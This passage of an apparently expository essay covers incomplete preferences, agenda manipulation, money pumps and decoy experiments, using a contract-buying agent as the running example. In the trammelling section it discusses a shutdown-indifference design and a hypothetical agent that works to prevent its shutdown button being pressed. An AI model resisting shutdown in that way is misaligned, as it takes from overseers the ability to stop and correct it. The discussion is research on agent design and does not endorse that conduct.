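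Three assumptions, plus a technical continuity condition, characterize this model. Choices must be consistent across menus with the same default. Making an option the default must never hurt it in a choice between two options. A sufficiently bad default must have no effect. For example, someone choosing between job offers in Boston and San Diego, whose default is to become homeless, would choose as if there were no default. Masatlioglu and Ok admit that the third assumption is less convincing if the default is a job in New York that the person is sure to leave, since that job might still affect how the person compares Boston and San Diego.

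In the general version, Q may be very small for one default and very large for another. An agent that holds z might refuse y but accept x, then accept y once it holds x. A supplier could exploit this by showing the same menu twice. Masatlioglu and Ok rule this out with a stronger assumption, which implies that if the agent ever picks y from a menu, it would keep y if y were the default. The constraint then becomes transitive. For a finite set of options, the agent behaves as though it had several criteria, considered only options that score at least as high as the default on every criterion, and picked the one with the highest total.

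Suppose the purchasing agent uses its two models as the criteria. X's total is 11, Y's is 10 and A's is 2.5. If the supplier shows all three contracts and the default is S, the agent picks X. If the default is A, X fails the comparison with A under fast growth, so the agent picks Y. The default changes the choice even though the agent switches away from it in both cases.

Showing everything at once therefore stops the supplier from using the order of offers, but not from using the default. If the supplier can divide the menu, it doesn't need to control the original default, because it can offer A alone, wait for the agent to accept, and then show X and Y together.

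### A single take-it-or-leave-it offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an agenda setter who puts one proposal to a vote against a fixed default, as in a local budget referendum. The setter can move the outcome away from what the median voter wants, and can move it further when the default is worse, because voters will accept a proposal that is only slightly better than the default.

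The same holds for strict acceptance, with the least favourable model in place of the pivotal voter. Suppose each extra unit of price lowers a contract's score by one on both models, as happens between Y and D. If the default is S, the supplier can add just under 4 units to the price of Y before the slow-growth model stops approving it. If the default is A, the limit is 3.5, and if it is D, the limit is 1.

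| Default S | Largest markup on X | Largest markup on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Every model must approve | just under 1 | just under 4 |
| The average score must rise | just under 5.5 | just under 5 |

Requiring every model to approve protects the agent well against high prices, particularly for a contract with one weak score. But buying an overpriced contract can still stop the agent from switching to others. If the supplier sells Y with a markup of 3.9, the agent holds (0.1, 2.1). The agent would then refuse X at its normal price, although it would accept Y at its normal price from another supplier.

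### Looking ahead

An agent that knows the agenda might avoid foreclosure by considering where each decision leads. *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (Barberà and Gerber, 2017) analyses this for committees whose members have complete rankings and reason backwards from the last vote. A change needs the support of a given number of voters, called the quota. If the voters are the models and the quota is all of them, the committee prefers one option to another exactly when the first dominates the second.

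In the amendment procedure, the first option faces the second, the winner faces the third, and so on. Barberà and Gerber find that, by choosing the order, an agenda setter can obtain under unanimity any result it could obtain under another quota. The results the setter can obtain under unanimity are exactly the Pareto set, which for the purchasing agent is the undominated set. A quota of one vote gives the setter an equally wide range of results.

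They prove these results for a version in which the later option wins unless the earlier one has enough support, and report that the results also hold when the earlier option wins unless the later one has enough support. The second version matches strict acceptance, because the agent keeps what it has unless the new option dominates it.

Looking ahead can reverse the effect of an agenda. Suppose the agent starts with S and knows that the supplier will offer A and then X. If it takes A, it will keep A when offered X, so taking A forecloses X. If it refuses A, it will later take X. Since A doesn't dominate X, the agent's models don't all approve taking A, so it waits and gets X.

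But the supplier can offer X first and A second. The agent then knows that it will keep X if it takes it, and end with A if it refuses. X doesn't dominate A, so the agent refuses X and ends with A, the trial package. Similarly, if the supplier offers X, Y and E after S, the agent ends with whichever comes last, whereas a short-sighted agent would take whichever comes first. Looking ahead therefore protects the agent from a particular order, but a supplier who knows that the agent looks ahead can choose a different one.

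The order makes no difference when one option beats every other under the quota and none of them beats it. Under unanimity, that option has to dominate the entire menu, as Y does on {Y, D, A}. Barberà and Gerber show that simple majority produces such a winner in the widest range of cases. When there is no such winner, another quota can give the setter less power than simple majority does. Suppose two voters rank the options z, y, x, two rank them y, x, z, and one ranks them x, z, y. Under the amendment procedure, a setter can obtain any of the three with a quota of three votes or five, but only y or z with a quota of four.

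Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that an agenda setter can easily compute an order that produces the desired winner if one exists, but that in their real-world voting data such control was typically impossible. If the voters' preferences are incomplete, however, working out which options could possibly win is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. The rarity of agenda control in the voting data gives little reassurance about an agent that requires unanimity, since such an agent has no clear winner whenever two undominated contracts remain.

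Barberà and Gerber also study the successive procedure, in which the committee accepts or rejects one option at a time and the first acceptance ends the process. Under every quota, this procedure gives the setter at least as much control over the outcome as the amendment procedure does, and sometimes more. Under unanimity, if an option needs everyone's support to pass, the setter can obtain only undominated options. If an option instead passes unless everyone prefers what would follow its rejection, a dominated option can win.

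In their example of the second version, two voters rank the options z, y, x, and the third ranks them y, x, z. The agenda is x, z, y. If the committee rejected x, it would then accept z, because only the third voter prefers y to z. The committee is therefore choosing between x and z. The third voter prefers x, so the committee does not unanimously reject it, and x wins even though all three voters prefer y to x.

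The storage contracts can produce the same result with only two models. Let the agenda be D, X, Y, with each contract going through unless both models prefer the alternative. Rejecting D would leave the agent with X, since Y doesn't dominate X. X doesn't dominate D either, so the agent accepts D, even though it knows that Y is on the agenda and is better than D on both models. A supplier might create this situation with an order that goes ahead unless the agent cancels it. Under strict acceptance, disagreement between the models stops a purchase instead of letting it through.

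### Letting a majority of the models decide

An agent could be less stubborn if it switched whenever most of its models approved. Suppose it has three models, which rank four options as follows:

| Model | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| First | w, z, y, x |
| Second | z, y, x, w |
| Third | y, x, w, z |

The agent starts with y. The supplier offers z, and the agent switches because the first two models approve. It then switches to w with the approval of the first and third models, and to x with the approval of the second and third. All three models rank x below y, so the agent would accept a switch back to y, and the supplier could charge a fee for it and start again. Under strict acceptance, the agent would have refused all three offers and kept y.

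According to *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that an agenda setter with a rich enough range of policies can use majority cycles to reach any outcome it wants, provided that voters judge each proposal without thinking about later ones. Such cycles typically connect every policy to every other if policies vary along two or more dimensions and voters have different ideal points. A unanimity rule prevents these cycles because dominance is transitive.

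Later research suggested that far-sighted voters could restrain the setter. Ali and colleagues find that this depends on the setter announcing all its proposals in advance. In their model, the setter instead chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote, and neither the setter nor the voters can commit to future decisions. A final round decides the policy.

One of their examples has the same structure as the table. Suppose the supplier ranks the options x, w, z, y from best to worst and has three rounds to move the agent away from y. In each round, the supplier offers its favorite of the options that a majority prefers to the agent's current holding.

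- *Third round.* If the agent holds w, the supplier offers x, and the second and third models approve.
- *Second round.* If the agent holds z, the supplier offers w. Accepting w leads to x, and refusing it leads to w one round later. Two models prefer x to w, so the offer passes.
- *First round.* The agent holds y and the supplier offers z. Accepting z leads to x, while refusing it leads to w. The same two models approve.

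The agent foresees the entire sequence and still ends with x, which is worse than y on every model. If the supplier had been limited to a fixed list, the best outcome it could have achieved was w, by planning to offer w first and then z.

Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the setter always gets its favourite policy if and only if the problem is "manipulable", meaning that for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. Problems are almost always manipulable in spatial models with three or more policy dimensions. The setter's power also depends on having a final deadline. Earlier studies of bargaining without a fixed end, which Ali and colleagues discuss, found that the possibility of endless reconsideration severely limits this power.

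Requiring a larger majority doesn't necessarily help. When the parties are dividing something valuable that they can transfer among themselves, the setter gets its favourite policy under any rule that gives nobody a veto. If q of the n voters must approve, n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, are enough, so three rounds are enough for a two-thirds majority.

The method is to make each offer worse for only one model. Suppose an agent with three short-sighted models holds a contract worth (6, 6, 6) and switches whenever two of them approve. It accepts (7, 7, 0), then (8, 0, 1), then (0, 1, 2). Two models gain at every step, but the final contract is far worse than the first on all three. A supplier could do this by adding rebates and fees to a contract.

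When everyone must approve, q equals n and the formula divides by zero. Ali and colleagues' results on transfers don't apply, because each voter can block a loss. But another of their results covers any voting rule, including unanimity. If there are finitely many options and all rankings are strict, you can find the outcome by repeatedly moving to the setter's favourite among the policies that voters would approve, under that rule, in place of the current one.

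So the setter still has some power despite the vetoes. Suppose the supplier earns most from D, and the purchasing agent starts with S. D dominates S, so the supplier offers D, the agent accepts, and the supplier never mentions Y. If the agent had started with X, the supplier couldn't have sold it D, however many rounds of offers it made. The vetoes protect whatever the agent already has, so their value depends on how good the default is.

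### Why consistent collective preferences require vetoes

A rule between majority and unanimity may reduce stubbornness, but even a rule that ignores only one dissenting model can produce a cycle. Suppose there are n models and n options. The first model ranks the options 1, 2, …, n. The second ranks them 2, 3, …, n, 1, and each later model starts one place further along. Option 1 is above option 2 on every model except the second, option 2 is above option 3 on every model except the third, and so on. Option n is above option 1 on every model except the first. If one objection never stops a switch, the supplier can lead the agent from option n down to option 1, one option at a time, and then back to option n.

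Allan Gibbard proved a general theorem about this in 1969. Suppose an agent has at least three options and forms its preferences from its models' rankings, subject to three conditions:

1. The method works whatever the rankings are.
2. If every model ranks x above y, the agent prefers x to y.
3. Whether the agent prefers x to y depends only on how the models rank those two.

If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, some group of its models forms an oligarchy. The agent prefers x to y whenever every member of the group ranks x higher. Each member also has a veto, so the agent never prefers x to y if any member ranks y higher.

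Gibbard kept completeness by letting the agent treat disagreement as a tie, although these ties need not be transitive. In 1984, John Weymark reached a similar conclusion for preferences that are transitive but may be incomplete. Both theorems relax assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow required preferences to be complete and fully transitive, and under those conditions the oligarchy has only one member, a dictator.

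The proof shows where the vetoes come from. Call a group of models decisive if the agent prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. The main step is to show that if two groups are decisive, the models that belong to both are also a decisive group. Suppose the models rank three options like this:

| Models | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| In both groups | x, y, z |
| In the first group only | z, x, y |
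| In the second group only | y, z, x |
| In neither group | z, y, x |

Every model in the first group ranks x above y, so the agent prefers x to y. Every model in the second ranks y above z, so the agent prefers y to z. By transitivity, it prefers x to z. But only the models in both groups rank x above z, and by the third condition, rankings of y can't affect how the agent compares x and z. Those models therefore determine the agent's preference between x and z even though all the others disagree. A similar argument from transitivity shows that a group able to do this for one pair of options can do it for every pair.

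The group of all the models is decisive by the second condition, so the overlap of all the decisive groups is the smallest decisive group, which is the oligarchy. It can't be empty, because then the agent would prefer x to z even if every model ranked z higher. If the agent preferred x to y despite an objection from a member of the oligarchy, the models that ranked x above y would have prevailed against the rest. They would then be a decisive group without that member, which is impossible because every decisive group contains the whole oligarchy.

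If the models' rankings have no ties, the agent prefers x to y exactly when every member of the oligarchy ranks x higher. So any agent that meets these conditions uses dominance, perhaps on only some of its models. The developer chooses how many models get a veto. The purchasing agent has two models, so removing either one's veto leaves it with one complete ranking. If only the slow-growth model counted, A could no longer foreclose X, but the agent would also ignore the risk of fast growth.

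The theorems cover only methods that use the models' rankings of each pair. An agent that takes a weighted average of the scores follows a completion and also considers how large the differences are. A big gain on one model can then outweigh a small loss on another, so the agent's preferences can be transitive without giving any model a veto.

The theorems also don't determine what an agent should do when its models disagree. An agent that follows strict acceptance keeps its current holding whenever they disagree, but an agent with the same vetoes could follow permissive acceptance and be willing to take the offer.

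## The order of offers when the agent accepts anything not worse

An agent that follows strict acceptance can get stuck with a poor contract such as the trial package A (0.5, 2), which it would never give up for the small plan X (10, 1). Under permissive acceptance, it could make that switch, because A doesn't dominate X. But the agent compares each offer only with what it holds at that moment, so a series of switches can leave it much worse off than when it started.

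### The money pump

Suppose the agent has X, and the supplier offers the medium plan Y (4, 6). X doesn't dominate Y, because Y scores higher if growth is fast, so the agent switches. The supplier then offers B, the small plan at a higher price, which scores (9, 0.5). Y doesn't dominate B either, so the agent switches again. It now has its original plan at a higher price and has lost 1 point under slow growth and 0.5 under fast growth. The supplier can then offer Y again, follow it with the small plan at an even higher price, and repeat.

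Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces this argument to Ruth Chang. The argument needs only that X dominates B and Y is incomparable with both, as in the small-improvement test.

If the supplier can write any contract, the agent's losses have no limit. Say the agent holds h, and the supplier wants it to take a contract z that h dominates. The supplier first offers a contract w that scores slightly higher than h on one model and slightly lower than z on another. Since h doesn't dominate w and w doesn't dominate z, the agent accepts w and then z. For example, an agent that holds Y would accept (4.1, −5.1) and then (−5, −5), which is worse on both models than buying nothing. With two or more models, the supplier can therefore move the agent from any contract to any other in at most two switches.

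The argument assumes that the agent is short-sighted, takes every offer it is permitted to take, and forgets what it gave up, none of which its preferences require. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls the scheme non-forcing, because the agent could refuse either offer without going against its preferences, and considers such schemes an implausible way to exploit anyone. If the agent stops at Y, the supplier has only swapped one contract for another, perhaps at its own expense.

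A refusal is less of a problem for a supplier that can repeat its offers. If the agent decides by flipping a coin, the supplier can offer Y until the agent takes it, and then offer B until the agent takes that. This requires four offers on average.

### Subagents and their vetoes

*Why Subagents?* argues that nobody can exploit a committee whose members must all agree to a change. In the money pump, the slow-growth model would veto the switch from X to Y. Wentworth treats a missing preference as a preference for keeping what one has, and gives financial markets as an example. A market has no single utility function, because what it holds depends on how earlier trades distributed wealth among the traders. But it doesn't give up money for nothing, because the traders agree to a deal only if none of them loses by it.

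Wentworth later changed position. In 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that a committee with vetoes misses gains its members could get by making a contract with each other. Suppose the purchasing agent has a 60% chance of starting with B and a 40% chance of starting with Y. It then gets one offer, Y if it has B or X if it has Y. Under strict acceptance, it refuses either offer, because the slow-growth model vetoes the switch from B to Y and the fast-growth model vetoes the switch from Y to X. The agent's average score is 7 under slow growth and 2.7 under fast growth.

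Now suppose that, before it learns the starting point, the agent commits to overriding the fast-growth model's veto always and the slow-growth model's veto with probability 2/3. It then has a 40% chance of moving from Y to X and a 40% chance of moving from B to Y. It is as likely as before to end up with Y, but it now has a 40% chance of X in place of a 40% chance of B, and X is better than B on both models. The averages rise to 7.4 and 2.9.

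In effect, the deal completes the agent's preferences at random. With probability 2/3, the agent acts as though it ranked the contracts X, Y, B, and otherwise as though it ranked them X, B, Y. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent has a reason to complete its preferences whenever some option is incomparable with both members of a ranked pair.

Thornley replied that their argument counts only against the short-sighted veto. An agent could instead compare whole sequences of trades, rule out any sequence that leads to a worse result than another available sequence, and choose freely among the rest. Such an agent would never adopt a policy of refusing both offers, because it could see that another policy has a better average on each model. It would therefore gain nothing from the deal.

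This reply shows that the agent can avoid the loss without changing its preferences, but it may still behave as if they were complete. Besides refusing both offers, the agent has three deterministic policies, and each fits a completion of its preferences. Accepting both offers fits the ranking X, Y, B. Accepting only X fits X, B, Y, and accepting only Y fits Y, X, B. The only sign that the agent's preferences are incomplete is that it is free to adopt any of the three.

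### Remembering what the agent turned down

An agent can also escape the money pump by keeping a record of the options it has turned down and, following Thornley's rule, never choosing anything worse than one of them. After giving up X for Y, it would refuse B, because X dominates B. It could still accept the very large plan E (1, 13), which X doesn't dominate.

Suppose offers come one at a time, and the agent keeps a list of everything it has refused or given up. It accepts any offer that dominates what it has, and it may accept an incomparable offer unless something on the list dominates that offer. Then nothing on the list ever dominates what the agent has.

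This is true at the start, when the list is empty. If the agent refuses an offer, that offer doesn't dominate its holding, so the claim stays true when the offer is added to the list. If the agent accepts an incomparable offer, neither its old holding nor anything on the list dominates the new one. If the offer dominates the current holding, anything on the list that dominated the offer would, by transitivity, also dominate the holding, and nothing on the list does.

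So if the supplier offers every option on a finite menu, the agent ends up with an undominated one. The table shows how many of the 120 possible orders of the five storage contracts lead to each outcome for an agent that starts with nothing and takes every offer its rule allows.

| Rule | X | Y | E | D | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict acceptance | 24 | 64 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Permissive acceptance without memory | 24 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 6 |
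| Permissive acceptance with memory | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Without memory, 26 of the orders leave the agent with a dominated contract, although the supplier has offered it a better one. With memory, the agent ends up with whichever of X, Y and E comes last. The supplier can still choose among the undominated contracts, but it can no longer use A to rule out X. The agent can keep its record short by deleting any entry that another entry dominates.

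Thornley covers a harder case, in which the agent can't always keep what it has. Suppose it gives up X for a trial that expires, and must then choose between B and an even more expensive version of the small plan. X dominates both, so the rule forbids choosing either. To exclude such cases, Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what trades are coming, and that it can predict its later choices. It would then give up X only if doing so could lead to something that X doesn't dominate.

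Under these assumptions, the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences. Suppose the rule forbids p because the agent turned down a better option, r, and the only alternative to p is q. If p dominated q, r would dominate q too. Both p and q would then be worse than r, and the agent would have foreseen this and kept r.

### Gustafsson's case against looking back

Gustafsson rejects memory as a solution, arguing that a rational choice depends only on the options still available. Once the agent has given up X, X shouldn't affect the choice between Y and B. Gustafsson concludes that the mistake must be the first switch, from X to Y, because it could lead to something worse than X and could not lead to anything better.

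But an agent that takes this precaution and ignores the past is open to a forcing money pump, which leaves it no permitted way out. Suppose it has X, and the supplier will offer B, then an even more expensive version of the small plan worth (8, 0.4), then Y, then D, the medium plan at a higher price (3, 5). Accepting any offer ends the process. The agent reasons backwards:

- *Fourth offer.* X and D are incomparable, so it might do either.
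- *Third offer.* Refusing Y could lead to D, which is worse than Y, and can't lead to anything better than Y. It would accept Y.
- *Second offer.* Refusing the contract worth (8, 0.4) leads to Y, which is incomparable with it. It might do either.
- *First offer.* Refusing B could lead to (8, 0.4), which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything better than B. It accepts B.

The agent takes a contract that is worse than X on both models, although it could have kept X by refusing four times. It does this because it doesn't trust its own later choices. Gustafsson adds that a supplier could extend the scheme to ruin the agent, by getting it to pay a large sum up front to avoid a long series of smaller payments.

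Gustafsson takes this as an argument that rationality requires complete preferences. One could equally take it as an argument against ignoring the past. If the agent remembers its refusals, it knows it won't take (8, 0.4) after refusing B, or D after refusing Y. Refusing B can then lead only to X or Y, so the agent has no reason to fear it. Honouring a sunk cost is usually a mistake because it makes people choose something they now consider worse. Thornley's rule only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open, so under Thornley's assumptions it doesn't make the agent choose something it considers worse.

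### Petersen's rule

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, developed the idea into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The rule applies to plans, which specify what the agent will do at every point it might reach. The agent may follow a plan if it meets two conditions:

1. The plan is acceptable given the options that remain.
2. At no earlier point was another acceptable plan better.

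The agent finds the acceptable plans by removing every plan that is worse than another, and then any plan that it considers exactly as good as a removed one. The purchasing agent never considers two different contracts exactly equally good, so its acceptable results are the undominated ones.

In the money pump, the possible results are X, Y and B. After the agent switches to Y, both Y and B meet the first condition, since neither dominates the other. But B fails the second condition, because X was available earlier and is better than B.

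Petersen calls an agent opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and proves that agents that follow the rule are opportunistic. When every result is certain, the proof is short. Suppose that a result v meets both conditions at some later point. If any result available at the start had dominated v, some undominated result would also have dominated v. That result would have been acceptable and better than v, which the conditions rule out. So v was undominated at the start. Conversely, a result that was undominated at the start stays undominated while it is available. The agent can therefore end up with any result that was undominated at the start, but no other.

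Petersen proves versions of this theorem for different ways of planning, assuming that the agent's preferences stay the same and contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. Choosing the best-looking plan afresh at each step works under uncertainty only if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. An agent that reasons backwards from its last decision doesn't need that restriction, but it does need the assumption about cycles. Petersen shows that without this assumption, backward reasoning can lead to a worse result than the agent could have had. The guarantee is immediate for an agent that picks a plan at the outset and sticks to it.

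### Planted refusals

Memory protects the agent from the money pump, but it also lets the supplier influence the agent with offers that are no longer available. Suppose the agent has X, and the supplier offers W, an improved medium plan worth (5, 7). X and W are incomparable, and the agent turns W down. The supplier then withdraws W and offers Y. The agent could have switched to Y before it saw W, but now it can't, because Y is worse than W, which it turned down.

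The incumbent supplier might do this to protect its sale of X from a rival that sells Y. W needs to be only slightly better than Y, so a contract worth (4.1, 6.1) would be enough. If the agent accepts W, the supplier can offer X again. The agent may switch back, since nothing it has turned down dominates X, and W then becomes one of the options it has given up. The risk for the supplier is that the agent keeps W.

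Refusing a more attractive offer rules out more contracts. If the agent refuses (9.9, 1000), it can no longer take anything that scores below 9.9 under slow growth and below 1,000 under fast growth. If it also refuses (1000, 0.9), almost the only contracts it can still take are improvements on X and near-copies of it, so the permissive agent becomes nearly as stubborn as a strict one. But a supplier would have to be very sure that the agent would refuse before making offers like these.

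The supplier can't stop the agent from accepting an offer that dominates its current holding, however many other offers the supplier plants first. This follows from the proof about the list. To block such an offer, an entry on the list would have to dominate it, and would then dominate the current holding too, so the agent would never have passed up that entry. The same holds if the supplier shows several contracts together, provided the agent never picks a contract dominated by another on the menu, by its current holding or by an entry on the list.

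The guarantee covers only direct switches. Suppose the agent has B, and the supplier sells X only to customers who have Y. If the agent has already passed over W, it can't switch to Y, so it never gets X, which is better than B on both models. Petersen's rule avoids this when the agent knows about the later offer, because the agent then judges the plan by its final option. W doesn't dominate X, so the agent may switch to Y to get X.

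The proof also assumes that the agent could have accepted everything on its list. Suppose its software records every contract it displays and doesn't buy, including those marked "sold out". An agent with no storage could then see a fictitious contract worth (100, 100) and refuse all five real ones. A similar problem arises if the agent keeps its list after a contract expires. If it passed up Y last year and has no storage now, it would refuse D even if D were the only contract on offer.

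The guarantee can also fail when the agent learns something new. Suppose the agent has X, has passed over W, and then finds out that slow growth is impossible. Only the fast-growth scores matter then, which are 1 for X, 6 for Y and 7 for W. Y is much better than X, but the rule forbids taking it because the agent passed over W, which is better still. A developer could fix all these cases by letting the agent accept anything that dominates its current holding, whatever is on the list. The exception would make no difference as long as the proof's assumptions held.

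### Trammelling

As an agent's list of rejected options grows, the rule may forbid more and more choices, until the agent behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. It matters particularly for Thornley's shutdown design, which depends on the agent having no preference between shutting down early and shutting down late. If the agent came to act as though it had one, the developer would get no benefit in return for the loss of performance that Thorstad attributes to such designs.

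Petersen first considers agents that know what they may face, even if some of it depends on chance. What an agent may choose is different from what it must choose, and from what it does choose. After the purchasing agent switches from X to Y, an observer can predict that it will refuse B, but the agent had been free to keep X. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will go, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay.

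An agent may also discover options that it had not considered. Petersen proves that if the discovery reveals new decisions but no new results, the agent remains free to choose among the results that were acceptable at the start. When new results appear, the agent sometimes has to choose a particular one of two incomparable options because the other is worse than something it passed up earlier. A manipulator can create this situation deliberately with a planted refusal.

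Petersen proves a limit on this manipulation for agents with transitive preferences that face no chance events. The agent can always choose among the available options if they are mutually incomparable and no option, available or not, dominates any of them. Petersen also proves a result for options that fall into separate classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none from different classes. The best option in each class then always stays open, so the agent has at least as many open options as there are classes.

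Thornley's trajectories form such classes, because the agent compares only trajectories of the same length. The storage contracts don't, because the agent can compare A with both Y and E but can't compare Y with E. The earlier result still guarantees a free choice among X, Y and E if only those five contracts exist. It guarantees much less against a supplier that can invent contracts, since the supplier can always create one that dominates Y.

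Wentworth objected, in a comment on Petersen's article, that this answer redefines the problem. If the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, all the trammelling has happened when it picked the plan. For shutdown, Wentworth cares about what the agent does, not which plans it could once have chosen. An agent that happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button might then work to prevent anyone from pressing it.

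Petersen agreed that having several permitted plans isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and added that Thornley's design imposes further conditions on how the agent chooses. Having several permitted plans matters because an agent with no preference between two outcomes has no reason to give anything up to make one likelier. Petersen also argued that using a completion to predict the agent's later choices would give wrong answers, since an agent that picked Y over X today might pick X tomorrow.

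Whether it could do so depends on how long it remembers. Suppose the agent buys X after passing up Y, and the supplier later withdraws Y and offers D. If the agent keeps its list permanently, it will never switch from X to D, so in practice the gap between X and D closes. If it clears the list after each purchase, the gap remains, but the supplier can still money-pump it by getting it to exchange X for Y, waiting for it to clear the list, and then offering B.

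## Experiments with people

The agent's selection rule determines what a supplier can achieve, and only experiments can show which rules people follow. Most of the relevant studies come from marketing research. In these studies, each person chooses from a small menu of options that differ on two attributes, such as price and quality. The two attributes correspond to the two growth models.

### The attraction effect

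Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film. Each menu contained a target and a competitor, neither better on both attributes, and some menus also contained a decoy that was inferior to the target but not to the competitor. Adding the decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, which violates regularity. The gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets.

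The decoy's position also mattered. In terms of the storage contracts, with Y (4, 6) as the target and X (10, 1) as the competitor, decoys equivalent to (3, 6), which is worse than Y only where Y is weak, gained the target 13 points. Those equivalent to (4, 5), worse only where Y is strong, gained it 4, and those equivalent to D (3, 5), worse on both attributes, gained it 8. A rule based only on strict dominance would predict the largest gain from D, since Y beats only D on both models and ties with each of the other decoys on one. Huber and colleagues suggested that people may notice dominance less easily when they have to check both attributes.

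Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. Comparing each student's choices with and without the decoys bears on Gerasimou's doubt about whether decoys ever reverse a settled choice. In 69 cases a student switched from the target to the competitor once the decoy was gone, but in 40 cases a student switched from the competitor to the target. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Some students may have repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect. Even so, the 40 switches to the target after its decoy was removed suggest that many of these students had no settled choice for a decoy to reverse.

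### The compromise effect

In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) proposed that people who can't decide look for the option that is easiest to justify. One justification is that the option beats another on the menu, and another is that it is the middle option. Simonson predicted the compromise effect from the second justification and found it in a pilot study with 147 students.

The main study had 372 students. Some chose among calculators with 8, 16 and 24 functions, and others among calculators with 16, 24 and 32. Calculators with more functions had a higher risk of needing repair. The 16-function model got 48% of choices when it was in the middle and 26% when it had the fewest functions. Across eleven such comparisons, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle, or compromise, option, and nine of the differences were statistically significant.

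The effect appeared even when the extreme option was not for sale. Students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 but was more likely to corrode. When the menu also described an unavailable 10-hour battery, 66% chose the 12-hour one, compared with only 40% when the unavailable battery lasted 16 hours. A supplier could therefore shift some buyers towards Y by advertising an extreme option like E that it cannot deliver.

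The same study replicated the attraction effect. Participants chose a cheap beer over a better, more expensive one 31% of the time. This share rose to 43% when the menu also included an inferior version of the cheap beer, and fell to 19% when it included an inferior version of the expensive one instead.

Simonson told half the students that the class would evaluate their decisions and might ask for explanations. Changing which brand had a decoy shifted choices by about 17 points more in this group. The compromise effect was only 2.6 points larger, which was not significant, although the difference had been significant in the pilot. When other subjects thought aloud while choosing, those who picked the dominating or middle option tended to deliberate more and find the decision harder. This fits the idea that decoys and extreme options influence people mainly when they can't rank the leading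 options, but a correlation can't establish it.

### The replication dispute

By 2014 the attraction effect was a standard topic in consumer research and popular books. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argued that it might be confined to options described entirely by numbers. They ran 38 studies, half of which used more realistic products, including drinks that people tasted, hotel rooms shown in photographs, and fruit. In one of these, they added diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between normal-strength cherry and grape. The share choosing normal-strength grape fell from 53% to 39%.

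None of the 19 realistic studies found a significant attraction effect. One found a significant effect in the opposite direction, called a repulsion effect. Adding an unappealing bottled water reduced the share of people who chose the water it resembled from 70% to 52%.

Other studies kept the options the same and changed only how one attribute was displayed. People saw a gamble's chance of winning either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality either as a rating or as a photograph.

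| Choice | Presentation | Target's share without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, 507 people | Percentage | 14% | 28% |
| | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, 791 people | Percentage | 21% | 37% |
| | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions, 240 people | Rating | 33% | 57% |
| | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

Frederick and colleagues found significant attraction effects in four of the five tests that used only numbers, two of the five that added pictures or words to the numbers, and none of the 27 in which people could experience or see at least one attribute directly. They also failed to reproduce several well-known results, including a classroom demonstration by the psychologist Dan Ariely in which a decoy apparently raised the target's share from 32% to 84%.

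Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year. According to Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, they listed conditions under which nobody should expect the effect:

- People already have a strong preference between the two main options.
- People can't easily see that the target dominates the decoy.
- People differ in how they weight the attributes.
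- People strongly like or dislike the decoy itself.

The first condition is plausible for many of the realistic products, since most people know whether they prefer cherry or grape. The last could explain why a mouldy orange doesn't help to sell a fresh one. The reply works less well for the gambles, because the decoy had no effect when the chances were shown on a wheel, even though people could evidently read it. People almost never chose the decoy in either format, and when Frederick and colleagues asked another group to estimate the chances from the wheel, their answers averaged 71% and 28% for true chances of 73% and 28%.

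Later evidence went against the effect in some settings. Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues had reported it in judgments of size, but in 2018 and 2022 Mikhail Spektor and colleagues found reversed effects when they arranged the shapes in a triangle. In 2021 Trendl and colleagues designed a test with films to satisfy all the conditions in the reply, and found no effect.

Rath and colleagues proposed a further condition. Suppose people have to pick the largest rectangle. The target is 10 by 5, the competitor is 5 by 10, and the decoy is 10 by 4. The decoy is wider than the competitor, so under the usual definition it is inferior only to the target. But a person who judges by area will see that it is smaller than both, since its area is 40 and theirs are each 50. Gerasimou's partially dominant choice implies that a decoy shouldn't favour either option if both dominate it.

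The experimenters therefore tested the shapes in pairs first. In the first of four experiments, 67 students compared the decoy with the target and with the competitor. The difference between the two comparisons was large for new star-shaped figures and smaller for rectangles. When the experimenters then showed three shapes in a triangle, the stars produced an attraction effect and the rectangles produced no effect in either direction.

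This could explain some failures with shapes, though it is unclear whether the same problem caused the null result with films. It also means a supplier can't rely on a decoy unless buyers perceive, when comparing the options as wholes, that it is worse than the target and better than the rival on some attribute. A specification sheet that shows this isn't enough. Decoys seem most reliable when buyers read a short table of numbers, which is how the purchasing agent receives its contracts.

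### Defaults against decoys

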